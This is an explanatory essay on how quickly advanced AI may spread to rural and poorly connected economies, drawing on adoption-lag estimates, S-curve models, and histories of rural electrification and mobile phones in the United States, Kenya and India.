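# How fast advanced AI spreads to rural and poorly connected economies

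## What does it mean for a technology to reach a place?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population, from first use to ordinary use. Economists and sociologists have traced it for hybrid corn, telephones, electric power and personal computers, and are now tracing it for artificial intelligence (AI). AI will probably spread most slowly in low-connectivity economies, where many people lack reliable electricity, an internet-capable device or affordable data. The length of that delay affects forecasts of job loss, governments' ability to notice and correct harm from AI systems, and the chance that rich and poor societies end up with lastingly different technology and incomes. To estimate the delay, researchers must first define what it means for AI to reach a place.

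A software firm and a farming village can both "have" AI. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) describes a team at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, whose engineers direct groups of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision). With these agents, the engineers put more of their effort into planning and design at the start.

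In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) describes a Kenyan farmer whose maize has fall armyworm, a crop pest. She speaks to a chat app in Kikuyu, photographs the leaves and gets a diagnosis, along with advice to apply a spray that she can't afford. It is also plausible that such a farmer would have to borrow the village's only smartphone. *让非洲小农户用上中国大模型，现实吗？* (钱, 2026), a report on a Chinese-built farming app for Kenya, quotes Stewart Collis of the Gates Foundation as saying that about 60 percent of the farming population in some places still use basic phones. Usually only better-off farmers and farm advisers own a smartphone.

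### Four stages

The word "arrival" can refer to any of four stages:

- Availability: someone in the place could use the technology. The signal reaches them and the app works in a language they speak.
- Trial: somebody there has used it at least once.
- Regular use: many people use it as an ordinary part of the week.
- Reorganisation: producers have changed how they work because of it, including who does which job and what they buy and sell.

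The Amazon team has begun to reorganise, while the village has only had a trial, which can happen quickly. Collis told 钱 about a group of women beekeepers in Bihar, in northern India, who had never spoken to a digital system in their own language. Ten minutes after they first tried an AI app, they were competing to ask it questions.

The sociologist Everett Rogers divided adoption into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) recounts that most failures come in the last two stages, after the decision to adopt. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) offers a reason why early use of AI is so much more common than deep use. A worker can ask a chatbot to draft an email without anyone else changing how they work, but the structural gains come only when an organisation redesigns the whole chain of tasks around AI.

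*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) proposes a way to classify workers from an AI agent's activity logs. It similarly distinguishes breadth (whether people use the tool at all) from depth (whether their work changes). Its numerical thresholds are only suggested defaults, tried out on synthetic data, so it is more useful for its vocabulary than for measurement. All three works are about organisations with staff and workflows. A farm household is worker, manager and firm at once, and nobody has an equally tidy scheme for it.

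Published figures on "AI adoption" mix the stages. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites official statistics showing that 20.0 percent of European Union enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 88 percent of organisations reported using AI in at least one business function. The gap probably comes partly from who answered and partly from the question, since an organisation with one department using a chatbot can answer yes in the survey. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT inside companies, calls adoption "only the beginning of deployment" and finds that use varies widely by firm, worker and seniority, even among firms that have bought the same system.

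### General-purpose technologies and their complements

Economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computers are others. Such a technology does little without its complements, the other things people need to make it useful, such as power, devices, skills, data and suitable organisation. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo point out in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* that cars needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops. The Kenyan farmer had a phone, a signal and a diagnosis, but she lacked another complement, the money for the spray.

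Because complements take time to build, the four stages can lie decades apart even at the frontier (the places, firms or AI models furthest ahead at a given time). *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) dates the adoption of electricity from the 1880s to the 1920s. Factories got the full benefit only after their owners rearranged them to suit the new power source, which slowed its spread. A forecaster in 1885 could have correctly dated electricity's arrival in American industry to either the 1880s or the 1920s, depending on the stage they meant.

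The same ambiguity affects comparisons of rich and poor countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives the lag for lower-income countries as about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for the internet. But when the Bank's economists compare the dates at which 3 percent of the population was using the internet, developing countries trail rich ones by only six years. By the same measure, the lag for ChatGPT is five months. The five-month and 20-year lags are not comparable, because 3 percent of people visiting a website in a given month is a very early stage of adoption.

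### The S-curve

Diffusion usually follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off at a ceiling. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest in 1957, and the standard formula is the logistic curve:

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of a population that uses the technology in year t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which use levels off. The speed r sets how steeply the curve climbs. While users are few, their number grows by roughly a fraction r each year. The midpoint t0 is the year when use reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest, by rK/4 a year. The curve follows from one assumption, that growth is proportional both to the share who already use the technology, because they pass it on, and to the room left below the ceiling. In symbols, ds/dt = r·s·(1 − s/K).

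In an invented example, a country's AI use has a ceiling of 80 percent of adults, a speed of 0.2 and a midpoint of 2045. One adult in a hundred uses AI by 2023, one in ten by 2035, half by 2047 and three-quarters by 2058. The date AI arrives can therefore differ by 35 years, depending on which of these stages counts as arrival. If the ceiling were 40 percent, perhaps because many villages have no power, AI use would never reach half of adults.

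Forecasters can estimate the speed fairly well from early user counts, but they can hardly estimate the ceiling at all. While use is far below the ceiling, the formula is almost the same as plain exponential growth, K·e^(r(t − t0)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint slightly later (three and a half years, at a speed of 0.2) therefore gives nearly identical numbers in those early years. In a country where 1 or 2 percent of people use AI, the data fit a future in which most people eventually use it about as well as one in which most never do.

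The ceiling can also move. *The AITG* describes a "low ceiling bias", in which a curve with a fixed ceiling, K, underestimates how far a technology will spread if it keeps gaining abilities. The paper proposes adding up three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI, but this method is designed for firms. In a village, the ceiling may rise for a more ordinary reason, such as a new power line or a cheaper phone.

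### Lag and intensity

The logistic curve shows the number of users but not how much each of them uses the technology. Fink and colleagues note that it no longer fits well when the measure includes intensity of use. Economists who compare countries therefore use two measures. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention, or its use at the frontier, and its first use in a given place. Intensity of use is how much a place uses a technology once it has arrived, relative to leading users.

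Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separate the two by their effect on a graph. Plot the amount of a technology in use (telephone lines relative to national income, say) over time for many countries, on a logarithmic scale. The countries trace much the same curve, except that some curves sit further to the right and some sit lower. A shift to the right is a longer lag, and a shift downwards is lower intensity. In simplified form, the curve is:

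y(t) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

In this equation, y is the logarithm of output that depends on the technology, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The constant a captures intensity, after the economists adjust for national income and general productivity. They can estimate D even without a record of the first user because the logarithm bends most sharply just after a technology arrives, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently.

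The distinction matters because poor countries can catch up with rich ones on lags while falling further behind on intensity, as Comin and Mestieri found they did over two centuries.

A third measure, the usage lag, combines the two. It is the number of years since the leading country used the technology as much as a given country does now. By this measure, Vietnam in 1994 was 14 years behind the United States in personal computers, because its usage had just reached the American level of 1980.

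Comin and Mestieri's model assumes that every new version of a technology reaches a country after the same delay D, which fits AI only in part. A clinic that runs a three-year-old AI model offline on a laptop fits this assumption, and is three years behind even if it uses the model every day. But a farmer with a data connection can talk to a recent model as soon as its maker updates the app. For AI that people use over the internet, differences between places may depend very little on the lag and almost entirely on the intensity of use.

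### What AI can do in late 2026

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, audio or code on request, such as a chatbot. By late 2026 the leading chatbots hold spoken conversations, interpret photographs, translate, and explain technical subjects at the level of a specialist. AI had matched the best people in competition mathematics by 2024 and has since improved well beyond that level. Agents can also use other software, check results and keep working towards a goal. In programming they often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so an engineer can spend the day planning and reviewing. Nearly all of this work happens on a screen. An agent can work out which spray to buy, compare prices and fill in a loan application, but people still have to lend the money and inspect the field.

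Cheaper versions of the same technology already run in poor places. Smallholders in India get guidance in local languages on crops, pests, weather and government support through basic smartphones, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). Small AI is cheap, task-specific AI that runs on ordinary devices or weak connections.

### Where people work

The economies that AI is entering are very different from those where companies design it. The World Bank reports that in low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half of all workers are self-employed. Most people in these small businesses work in farming, retail, or food and lodging. Software developers, financial analysts and marketing staff, who use generative AI most, make up a smaller share of the workforce than in rich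 countries.

The self-employed share is even higher in low-income economies alone. Brink News' *Self-Employment Is Highest in Lower-Income Economies* put it at 80.3 percent, using World Bank data from around 2019.

Most of this work is also informal, meaning that social security, legal protection and safety rules do not adequately cover it. Worldwide, 57.8 percent of workers were informal in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment*. Macao News, reporting on the *Employment and Social Trends 2026* study, gave rates of 90.2 percent for low-income countries and 83.4 percent for lower-middle-income ones.

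These employment patterns affect all four stages. A self-employed trader can try a chatbot without permission, so trial may come quickly. But she has no IT department, training budget or colleagues to learn from, and few workflows to redesign. In a one-person business, reorganisation might mean planting a different crop or selling to a different buyer, which would barely show up in business statistics. The World Bank's survey of AI adoption covers only formal firms with at least five employees, so it misses more than half of the workforce in these countries.

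### Poor countries and the countryside of rich ones

Rural areas of rich countries can have weak connections too, but they have most of the other complements. Pethe lists those available to American farmers. The Cooperative Extension System, which Congress created in 1914, links more than 100 universities to advisers and research stations near most of the country's 3,000 counties. Farmers can also hire private crop consultants, and they have federal crop insurance, soil surveys, weather stations and a credit system specifically for them. An American farmer who gets the same armyworm diagnosis from the same app can pay for the spray much more easily.

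India has about one public adviser for every 1,150 farmers. The recommended ratio is one for every 750, and government advisers reach only about 10 percent of farm households. Kenya has roughly one adviser for every 5,000 farmers, compared with a benchmark of one for every 400. Advisers are 22 times more likely to reach large-scale farmers than farmers with less than a hectare.

An AI adviser adds more where there was no human one, so a Kenyan smallholder may gain more from a chatbot than an American farmer does. But farmers need credit and insurance to act on advice, and a chatbot does not supply them. A remote American county that lacks only good broadband could get it through a public programme in a few years. A Kenyan village may lack the connection, phones, credit and insurance, and each would take a different amount of time to arrive.

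## How long did earlier technologies take to reach poor countries?

There is no record of the first telephone call, lorry or tractor in most poor countries. Historians instead have yearly national totals, such as telegrams sent, electricity generated or cars on the road, which often begin years after the technology arrived. Economists estimate the arrival date from the shape of the curve these totals form over time.

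### Dating an arrival from a curve

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) introduced a method for telling whether a curve has shifted right (a longer lag) or down (lower intensity). Comin and Mestieri later extended the method.

The curve bends because Comin and Hobijn assume that a technology is a growing family of versions and that producers gain from having more versions to choose from. Each new version adds less than the one before, so a country gains much more from its third version than from its hundred-and-first. Use therefore rises steeply at first and then settles into a steady climb.

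To isolate the bend, the economists have to strip out the other reasons why use grows. Slightly simplified, their equation is:

y(t) = a + n + b·t + g·[0.3·ln(t − τ − D) − 0.7·(n − p)]

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, n is the logarithm of national income and p that of population. As before, τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag and a captures intensity. The equation includes n because bigger economies use more of everything, and the last term because higher wages make it more expensive to produce anything with the technology. The term b includes the technology's steady improvement, and g measures how strongly demand responds to price. The 0.3 and 0.7 come from other research on firms' price markups and labour's share of income.

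Comin and Mestieri first estimate b and g by fitting this equation to data from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records. They then hold b and g fixed for every other country, assuming that a technology improves at the same pace everywhere and that demand responds to price in the same way. That leaves two unknowns for each country and technology, D and a.

The bend in the curve determines the estimate of D, because the logarithmic term adds 0.3·g/(t − τ − D) to yearly growth. If g is about 4.6, as Comin and Mestieri's average estimates imply, the term adds about 14 percentage points ten years after a technology arrives and less than 3 after fifty years. So if a country's electricity output in 1960 was growing 14 percentage points a year faster than income and the common trend can explain, electricity probably arrived there around 1950.

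The economists estimate a, the intensity of use, from the final height of the curve. After many decades the curves have almost straightened, and those of countries with similar incomes rise in parallel. The date of arrival then explains little of the gap between them, so the economists make a small correction for the lag and attribute the rest to intensity.

Countries differed both in when they adopted steam and motor merchant ships and in how much they then used them. An American inventor patented a steamboat in 1788, and Comin and Hobijn estimate that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. The estimates for Argentina and Japan are later because of the shape of their curves of ship use over time. Argentina's curve is steeper than the American one in most years, and Japan's is steeper still. Japan's curve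 also sits higher than Argentina's because Japan used ships more, even though it started later.

In a 2014 draft, Comin and Mestieri made a similar comparison for two technologies. Indonesia's adoption curve for ships lies 131 years behind Britain's and 0.9 below it on a logarithmic scale. This means that, after adjusting for the delay, Britain used about two and a half times as much of the technology relative to national income. Vietnam's curve for personal computers lies only 11 years behind the American one but 1.6 below it, so the United States used about five times as much by the same measure.

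### What the estimates look like

Comin and Mestieri applied the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries, from a cotton-spinning machine of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. They compare 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan, with the rest of the world. The average lag across all countries and technologies is 42 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Lag in the slowest tenth of countries (years, at least) | Average intensity (Western level = 100) |
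|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 171 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 180 | 75 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 114 | 72 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 92 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 71 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 65 | 27 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 69 | 30 |
| Harvesters | 1912 | 36 | 48 | 24 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 17 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 19 | 48 |
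| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 9 | 47 |

The averages cover every country with a usable estimate, including rich ones. Farm machinery has some of the lowest intensities, probably because a harvester requires large fields, credit and a nearby mechanic.

Comin and Hobijn's earlier study of 15 technologies in 166 countries gave a similar average lag of 47 years, which became 45 in the version published in 2010. Lags varied more by technology than by country. Differences between technologies account for 54 percent of the variation, differences between countries for 18 percent, and an overlap between the two for 11 percent.

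Comin and Mestieri report that non-Western countries use technologies at 47 percent of the Western level. That figure is probably too high, because 306 of the 1,189 estimates it averages are for Western countries, whose average is 100 percent by definition. Without those, the non-Western average is about 36 percent.

The gap in raw quantities, such as the number of machines, is much wider than the 47 percent figure suggests, because intensity in the model works like productivity. At the same income, a 1 percent difference in intensity goes with a difference of about 4.6 percent in what a country produces with the technology.

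### Lags shrank while use diverged

Newer technologies reached every group of countries sooner after their invention, and this lag fell fastest in the poorer ones. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag is about 1.1 percent shorter in non-Western countries and 0.8 percent shorter in Western ones. On Comin and Mestieri's trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took 79 years to reach non-Western countries and 37 to reach Western ones, while one invented in 1983 took 14 and 11. The gap between the two groups shrank from 42 years to about three.

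The delay between a technology's invention and its adoption was shrinking long before computers. Comin and Hobijn found that the delay was 4.3 years shorter on average for technologies invented ten years later, and that this rate was almost the same before and after 1950.

The gap in how intensively Western and non-Western countries use a technology is wider for newer technologies. Comin and Mestieri's trend line for non-Western countries falls by about 0.5 percent for each later year of invention, from 55 percent of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about 24 percent for one invented in 1983.

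"Diverged" here means that the gap between rich and poor countries is wider for newer technologies than for older ones, not that it widened over the decades for a given technology, such as telephones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4 percent a year. Both findings can hold because a late start matters less each year, so latecomers catch up for a while, but they level off below the rich countries, and further below with newer technologies.

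The decline in intensity may not have been steady. In the table, spindles, ships and rail freight are all above 70 percent, telephones, cars and farm machinery are far lower, and digital technologies are in between. Comin and Mestieri accept that there could have been a single break around 1860 instead. They prefer a linear trend because it fits better, but it explains only 11 percent of the variation among non-Western countries, so the direction of the decline is more credible than its exact rate.

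How far a country lags behind others can also change. Comin and Hobijn found that sub-Saharan Africa got the telegraph 30 years later than the average country and the telephone 10 years later, but the newest technologies only one or two years later. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did. They adopted newer technologies about as fast as rich countries did, while their incomes were growing rapidly.

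More recent work suggests that the gap in intensity has started to close. Fink and colleagues, at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), re-estimated the model with 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. For mobile networks since 1990, they put intensity in developing countries at 110 percent of the advanced-economy level for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* describes a gap that first widened and is now narrowing.

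The data behind those three figures count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. A village next to a 4G mast counts in full even if nobody there owns a smartphone. For mobile phones and the internet, the data count people who have them, and Fink and colleagues' own estimates are 43 percent for mobile phones and 44 percent for the internet. Their evidence shows that signals now spread widely in poor countries, but not that use has caught up.

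### From curves to incomes

In 1820, average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the non-Western average, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times as high. Comin and Mestieri ask how much of the growth in this gap their two trends can explain.

They simulate a world in which the best available technology improves slowly until 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine, and then fast enough to raise incomes by 2 percent a year in the long run. Western and non-Western countries adopt each new technology with the lags and intensities implied by the trend lines. Simulated growth picks up around 1830 in the West and around 1870 elsewhere. Between 1820 and 2000, the income gap between the two groups grows by a factor of 2.95, compared with 3.9 in the historical data. The claim that technology diffusion accounts for about three-quarters of the divergence comes from this comparison.

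The economists then rerun history with one trend switched off:

- If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.
- If lags had stayed at their pre-industrial level, the gap would have grown by a factor of 3.5 rather than 2.95.

Long delays in new technologies reaching poor countries account for about half of the widening of the income gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shorter delays helped narrow the gap, but poor countries' lower use of the technologies widened it.

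The three-quarters estimate depends on several assumptions. If demand for technology rises faster than income, as the histories of the rich countries suggest, the share falls to 67 percent. Other reasonable assumptions about where growth comes from give shares from about 64 to 84 percent, and a 2013 version of the paper gave 80 percent. The simulation also matches the final gap closely only because two errors roughly cancel. It starts with a gap of 2.5 in 1820 instead of 1.9, and then widens it too slowly.

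A bigger difficulty is that intensity is a residual, so it includes anything that holds back the use of a particular technology, such as taxes, bad roads, scarce credit and lobbying by the owners of older businesses. Comin and Mestieri looked for a cause of the divergence and did not find one. Newer technologies don't need systematically more capital than older ones, and the quality of institutions has converged across countries since 1820, so neither is an obvious explanation. "Accounts for" therefore describes an arithmetic result and doesn't identify what a government should fix.

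Income and technology use may also affect each other. The curves assume that income drives the use of each technology, while the simulation assumes that technology drives income. Comin and Hobijn defend the first assumption on the grounds that the technologies they study are a few among many. That defense is reasonable for liver transplants, but less so for electricity.

### The World Bank's 80, 40 and 20 years

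Comin and Mestieri's average lags are 110 years for steam and motor ships, 47 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. The World Bank's lags for the steam engine, electricity and the internet look like a simplified version of these figures.

The two sets of numbers cover different countries, since Comin and Mestieri's averages include rich ones, and they measure arrival differently. Comin and Mestieri estimate when a country first used a technology. The Bank's economists also describe their sequence as the gap between first use in rich countries and wide adoption in poorer ones, which happens much later than a poorer country's first use. The internet could therefore take 6 years by one measure and 20 by the other if, for example, a university went online soon after 1983 but most of the country waited two more decades.

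The measured lag also depends on the starting point. Comin and Mestieri count from the year of invention, so their lags include years when rich countries were waiting too. The United States, for example, took 25 years to adopt steamships. In the extreme case of solar power, Fink and colleagues put the average lag at 56 years, counting from the first silicon cell in 1954, but for much of that time panels were too expensive for almost anyone.

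It is unclear what starting point the Bank's figures use. The Bank cites Comin and Mestieri for the sequence, and the numbers are very close to their trend line for non-Western countries, which gives 79 years for a technology from 1820, 41 for one from 1882 and 20 for one from 1950. If the sequence comes from that line, it counts from invention, and the delays behind rich countries would be much shorter, at about 42, 18 and 6 years. Those shorter delays would be the better comparison for forecasting how far first use of AI in poor countries will trail first use in rich ones, but they don't show when use would become widespread.

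### How far to trust the estimates

Comin and Hobijn excluded about a third of their 1,278 country-technology pairs. They dropped 394 because the estimated arrival was more than ten years before the invention, and another 51 because the estimates were too imprecise. Comin and Mestieri kept 65 percent of their pairs, and Fink and colleagues kept 57 percent. The losses vary widely by technology. Fink and colleagues have a usable lag for telephones in 49 of 139 countries, and for fertiliser in 20 of 117.

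Comin and Hobijn attribute some of the failures to records that are too noisy to show a bend or that begin too long after the technology arrived to capture it. They attribute others to decolonisation or civil war, which made the curve bend the wrong way in some African countries. Because these problems are more common in poor countries and for old technologies, where lags were longest, they conclude that their average lags for poor countries are probably too short.

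The filter is loose for recent technologies. Comin and Mestieri accept an arrival date before the invention if it falls within a margin of error, which shrinks from 20 years for a technology invented in 1800 to 5 years for one invented in 2000. For the internet the margin is about six years, as long as the average lag. The estimates can show that the internet arrived quickly, but they can't reliably rank countries whose lags differ by two or three years.

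Comin and Hobijn tested their method on artificial data with known lags, and it recovered the lags to within about two weeks on average. But they generated the data with their own model, so the test shows only that the method works if the model is right. Comin and Mestieri ran a more useful check by letting the strength of the bend differ between countries. In 94 percent of cases they could not reject the assumption that it was the same everywhere, and the lags estimated with and without that assumption were closely correlated. But because the records are noisy, failing to reject the assumption is weak support for it.

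The choice of technologies also makes past diffusion look faster than it was. The historical database covers 104 technologies, and Comin and Mestieri picked the 25 that had broad coverage in rich and poor countries and data on the early years. A technology that never spread beyond a few rich countries would not qualify. If a country never adopted one of the 25, it is left out of that technology's average instead of adding a very long lag. The 42 years is therefore the typical lag for successful technologies in countries that eventually adopted them.

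Every estimate is for a whole country. The electricity data measure total national power generation, which can rise for decades because of demand from a capital city and a few mines. Nigeria's 1959 arrival date for modern ships refers to its merchant fleet, not to how people in the interior travelled. The 47-year lag for electricity is roughly how long a country waited for its first serious use of power, and many farm households waited far longer for electric light.

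## Why did electricity, phones and the internet reach the countryside at different speeds?

By 1930, 85 percent of non-farm households in the United States had electricity, but fewer than 10 percent of farms did. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) shows that farms took another 30 years to catch up.

In western Kenya, mobile phones reached farming villages well before electricity did. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, followed households that had no mains power in 2013. A few years later, 85 percent of the comparison group owned a mobile phone but only 12 percent had a grid connection, though all of them lived within 600 metres of a transformer. Remoteness can't explain the difference, because both figures are for the same households.

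### Electricity on American farms

Private utilities stayed out of the countryside because customers there were expensive to reach. A mile of line served 50 to 200 customers in a city and about three in the country, according to a 1925 trade publication that Lewis and Severnini quote. In the early 1930s a mile of rural line cost $13,500 to $16,000 in 1990 dollars, or about $5,000 per farm. In the 1920s the utilities' trade association built lines to 359 families as a trial and lost $8,000 on a $94,000 investment.

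Utilities also believed that farmers would use too little electricity to be worth serving. An experiment at Red Wing, Minnesota, cast doubt on that. Between 1923 and 1928, eight farms there received power along with appliances and farm machines, and they used 50 percent more electricity than the organisers had predicted. About 70 percent of it went on lighting, pumping water and household appliances. But the equipment was free, so utilities still didn't know how much power farmers would use if they had to buy their own.

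The federal government tackled both problems with cheap credit. In 1935 it set up the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which lent money to build rural lines and wire farms. Most of the borrowers were cooperatives that farmers formed and owned. Two other federal agencies, both founded in 1934, helped households borrow for wiring and appliances. Under the REA the cost of a mile of line fell below $7,200. By 1955 the agency had financed more than 1.4 million miles of line and was serving 4.8 million rural customers.

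Farms got electricity later than other households but adopted it at a similar speed. The share of non-farm households with electricity rose from 5 percent in 1900 to 85 percent in 1930, while the share of farms rose from under 10 percent in 1930 to nearly all by 1960. The midpoint of the S-curve for farms came roughly 25 years later, mostly because no one had yet built power lines to the farms.

To measure electricity's effects on these places, Lewis and Severnini needed counties that got it for reasons unrelated to their own prospects, so they used the openings of more than 600 large power plants between 1930 and 1960. Utilities chose the sites mainly for low costs and to serve urban demand, and rural customers used less than a tenth of the output. They compared rural counties that ended up closer to a plant with similar counties that did not.

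In the short run, farm employment and farm population held up better where power arrived, and land and house prices rose. Local incomes and the rest of the economy hardly changed. Lewis and Severnini estimate from the rise in land prices that a typical farm would have given up 24 percent of its annual income, or about $2,400 a year, for electricity. With three farms to the mile, the REA's lines cost at most about $2,400 per farm, so a year of benefits would have covered construction. The estimate relies on a model in which people move freely and land prices reflect what electricity is worth to them. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the lines were worthwhile unless it is many times too high.

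About 60 percent of the benefit of electricity came from better homes rather than more productive farms, and income statistics miss most of that. A washing machine saved around nine hours a week, and pumped water saved a typical household a mile of walking a day.

Early access also had lasting effects. By 2000, counties that got power early had 15 percent more people and 18 percent more jobs than similar counties that got it late, even though all of them had been electrified for decades. Some of this growth was probably activity that would otherwise have gone to the late counties, which the comparison can't separate from new activity.

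### Electricity in Kenyan and Indian villages

Kenya's government founded a similar agency, the Rural Electrification Authority, in 2007. It connected public places first, and by June 2014 it reported that 89 percent of the country's 23,167 market centres, secondary schools and clinics had power. But Lee and colleagues found that 94.5 percent of homes near the transformers in 150 communities had no connection in 2013. Households had to pay a fixed connection fee of $398, in an area where most people's annual income was below $1,000.

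In an experiment with the Authority, the economists then randomly chose 75 of the communities and offered households there a lower price for eight weeks, with basic indoor wiring included. The usual fee applied in the other 75.

| Price of a connection | Share of households that connected |
|---|---|
| $398 (usual fee) | 1.3% |
| $284 | 7.1% |
| $171 | 23.7% |
| Free | About 96% |

The government had expected far more households to pay. In 2015 it announced a programme, funded mainly by the African Development Bank and the World Bank, to connect four million households at a price of $171 each. Based on the experiment's results, fewer than a quarter would pay that much.

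Each connection cost an average of $1,226 to build, and would still have cost about $739 if everyone in a community had connected at once. Lee and colleagues estimate from the prices people accepted that a connection was worth only $147 to the average household.

People who got connected averaged only about 11 kilowatt-hours a month in the second follow-up survey, compared with about 70 for neighbours who had electricity before the experiment. Few new customers bought many appliances. Surveys 16 and 32 months after connection found no detectable improvement in assets, consumption, health or children's test scores, though people worked somewhat more hours and reported being more satisfied with life.

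Many households probably wanted electricity but could not raise the money in eight weeks. In a survey before the experiment, 58 percent said they would pay $171 for a connection, but only 27 percent said so if they had to pay within six weeks. But even the answers without a deadline imply an average value of about $447 per household, which is below the lowest estimate of the cost. Households could also buy solar systems on credit, and only 14 percent of the comparison group had one by the follow-up surveys.

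Thirty-two months may also be too soon to see the benefits, though evidence from Rwanda makes that less likely. *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection* (Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues) covers 41 communities up to a decade after the grid arrived. Nearly half of households still had no connection, and those that did used little electricity, with no increase over time.

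India's results depend on village size. Burlig and Preonas (2024), in *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, studied a national electrification programme that began in 2005 and reached more than 400,000 villages. The central government funded the lines, and households below the poverty line got free connections. The programme's first phase covered only places with at least 300 people, so the economists could compare villages just above and just below that cutoff. To study larger villages, they also compared districts that joined early with districts that joined later.

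The programme increased electricity use but had changed household spending very little after three to five years. Burlig and Preonas estimated what full electrification would have achieved. Over 20 years, the annual return was 0 percent in villages of 300 people, 13 percent in villages of 1,000 and 33 percent in villages of 2,000. Governments usually look for a return of 10 to 12 percent. The largest villages probably did better because the cost per household was lower and because local businesses grew, which did not happen in smaller places. The estimates for large villages are imprecise, but Burlig and Preonas calculated that full electrification had about a 90 percent chance of paying off in villages of 2,000 people and less than a 27 percent chance in villages of 300.

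American farms seem to have gained much more from electricity than Kenyan ones because they had more of the things needed to use it productively. American farmers could borrow to buy pumps, milking machines and refrigerators, and they had the land and livestock to use them. Most of the newly connected Kenyan households could not afford such things. Lewis and Severnini suggest that limited credit may explain part of the difference.

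Studies of household electrification also disagree because they differ in their methods, the populations they cover and how far the benefits could spread to neighbours, according to a later review by Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020). Burlig told the Harris School of Public Policy that home solar systems or small local grids may be a better use of money than extending the main grid to the smallest and most remote villages.

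### Mobile phones

Mobile phones were among the fastest-spreading technologies in history, as Suri and Jack (2016) note in the supplement to *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*. One mast can serve everyone in range, so a phone company does not have to run a wire to each house.

As a rough calculation, suppose a mast costs $100,000 and covers everyone within 10 kilometres, and a power line costs what the REA paid, about $4,500 a kilometre. With 20 households per square kilometre, the mast costs $16 per household and the line about $1,000, assuming evenly spaced houses about 220 metres apart. With one household per square kilometre, the mast costs about $320 per household and the line about $4,500.

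The mast is much cheaper in both cases, but its cost per household rises faster as people live further apart. That helps explain why phone service reached ordinary farming districts quickly but is still missing from some deserts and mountains, where a mast may have only a few dozen customers.

Prepaid credit made poor customers profitable for phone companies. Customers buy airtime in small amounts before they use it, so the company doesn't need to check their credit or chase unpaid bills, and they can spend nothing in a bad month. Handsets also became much cheaper, and neighbours could share one. A Kenyan household, by contrast, had to pay $398 up front for an electricity connection.

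Phones spread fastest where they paid for themselves quickly. Phone companies extended service in stages along the northern coast of Kerala, India, between 1997 and 2000. For *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) surveyed 300 fishing crews at 15 beach markets every week from 1996 to 2001, before and after service reached each stretch of coast.

Before they had phones, fishermen almost always sold at their home beach because they couldn't find out prices elsewhere while at sea. One morning in January 1997, 11 boats at the Badagara market found no buyers and dumped their sardines, while 27 buyers at other markets within 15 kilometres were about to leave without any fish.

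Once they had phones, the fishermen called buyers in several markets before deciding where to land, and a third or more of them sold outside their home market on a typical day. The gap between the highest and lowest prices in a region fell from around 8 rupees a kilogram to 1 or 2. Unsold catches, which had affected 5 to 8 percent of boats a day, disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8 percent, and consumers paid about 4 percent less. These changes reached each stretch of coast only when its own phone service began, so a general trend in the fishing industry is unlikely to explain them.

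A handset cost about 5,000 rupees, and the extra profit from using it covered that in less than two months. Between 60 and 75 percent of boats had a phone within the study period, most of them within months of service starting, compared with less than 5 percent of the area's general population. Everyone on that coast had the same signal, so the difference probably came from how much more a phone was worth to the fishermen and from their ability to pay. Boats without phones also earned more, because other boats no longer crowded the same beach on days with a big catch.

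Companies put up masts to serve the coastal cities, and the signal also carried about 25 kilometres out to sea. No government or charity paid for the service.

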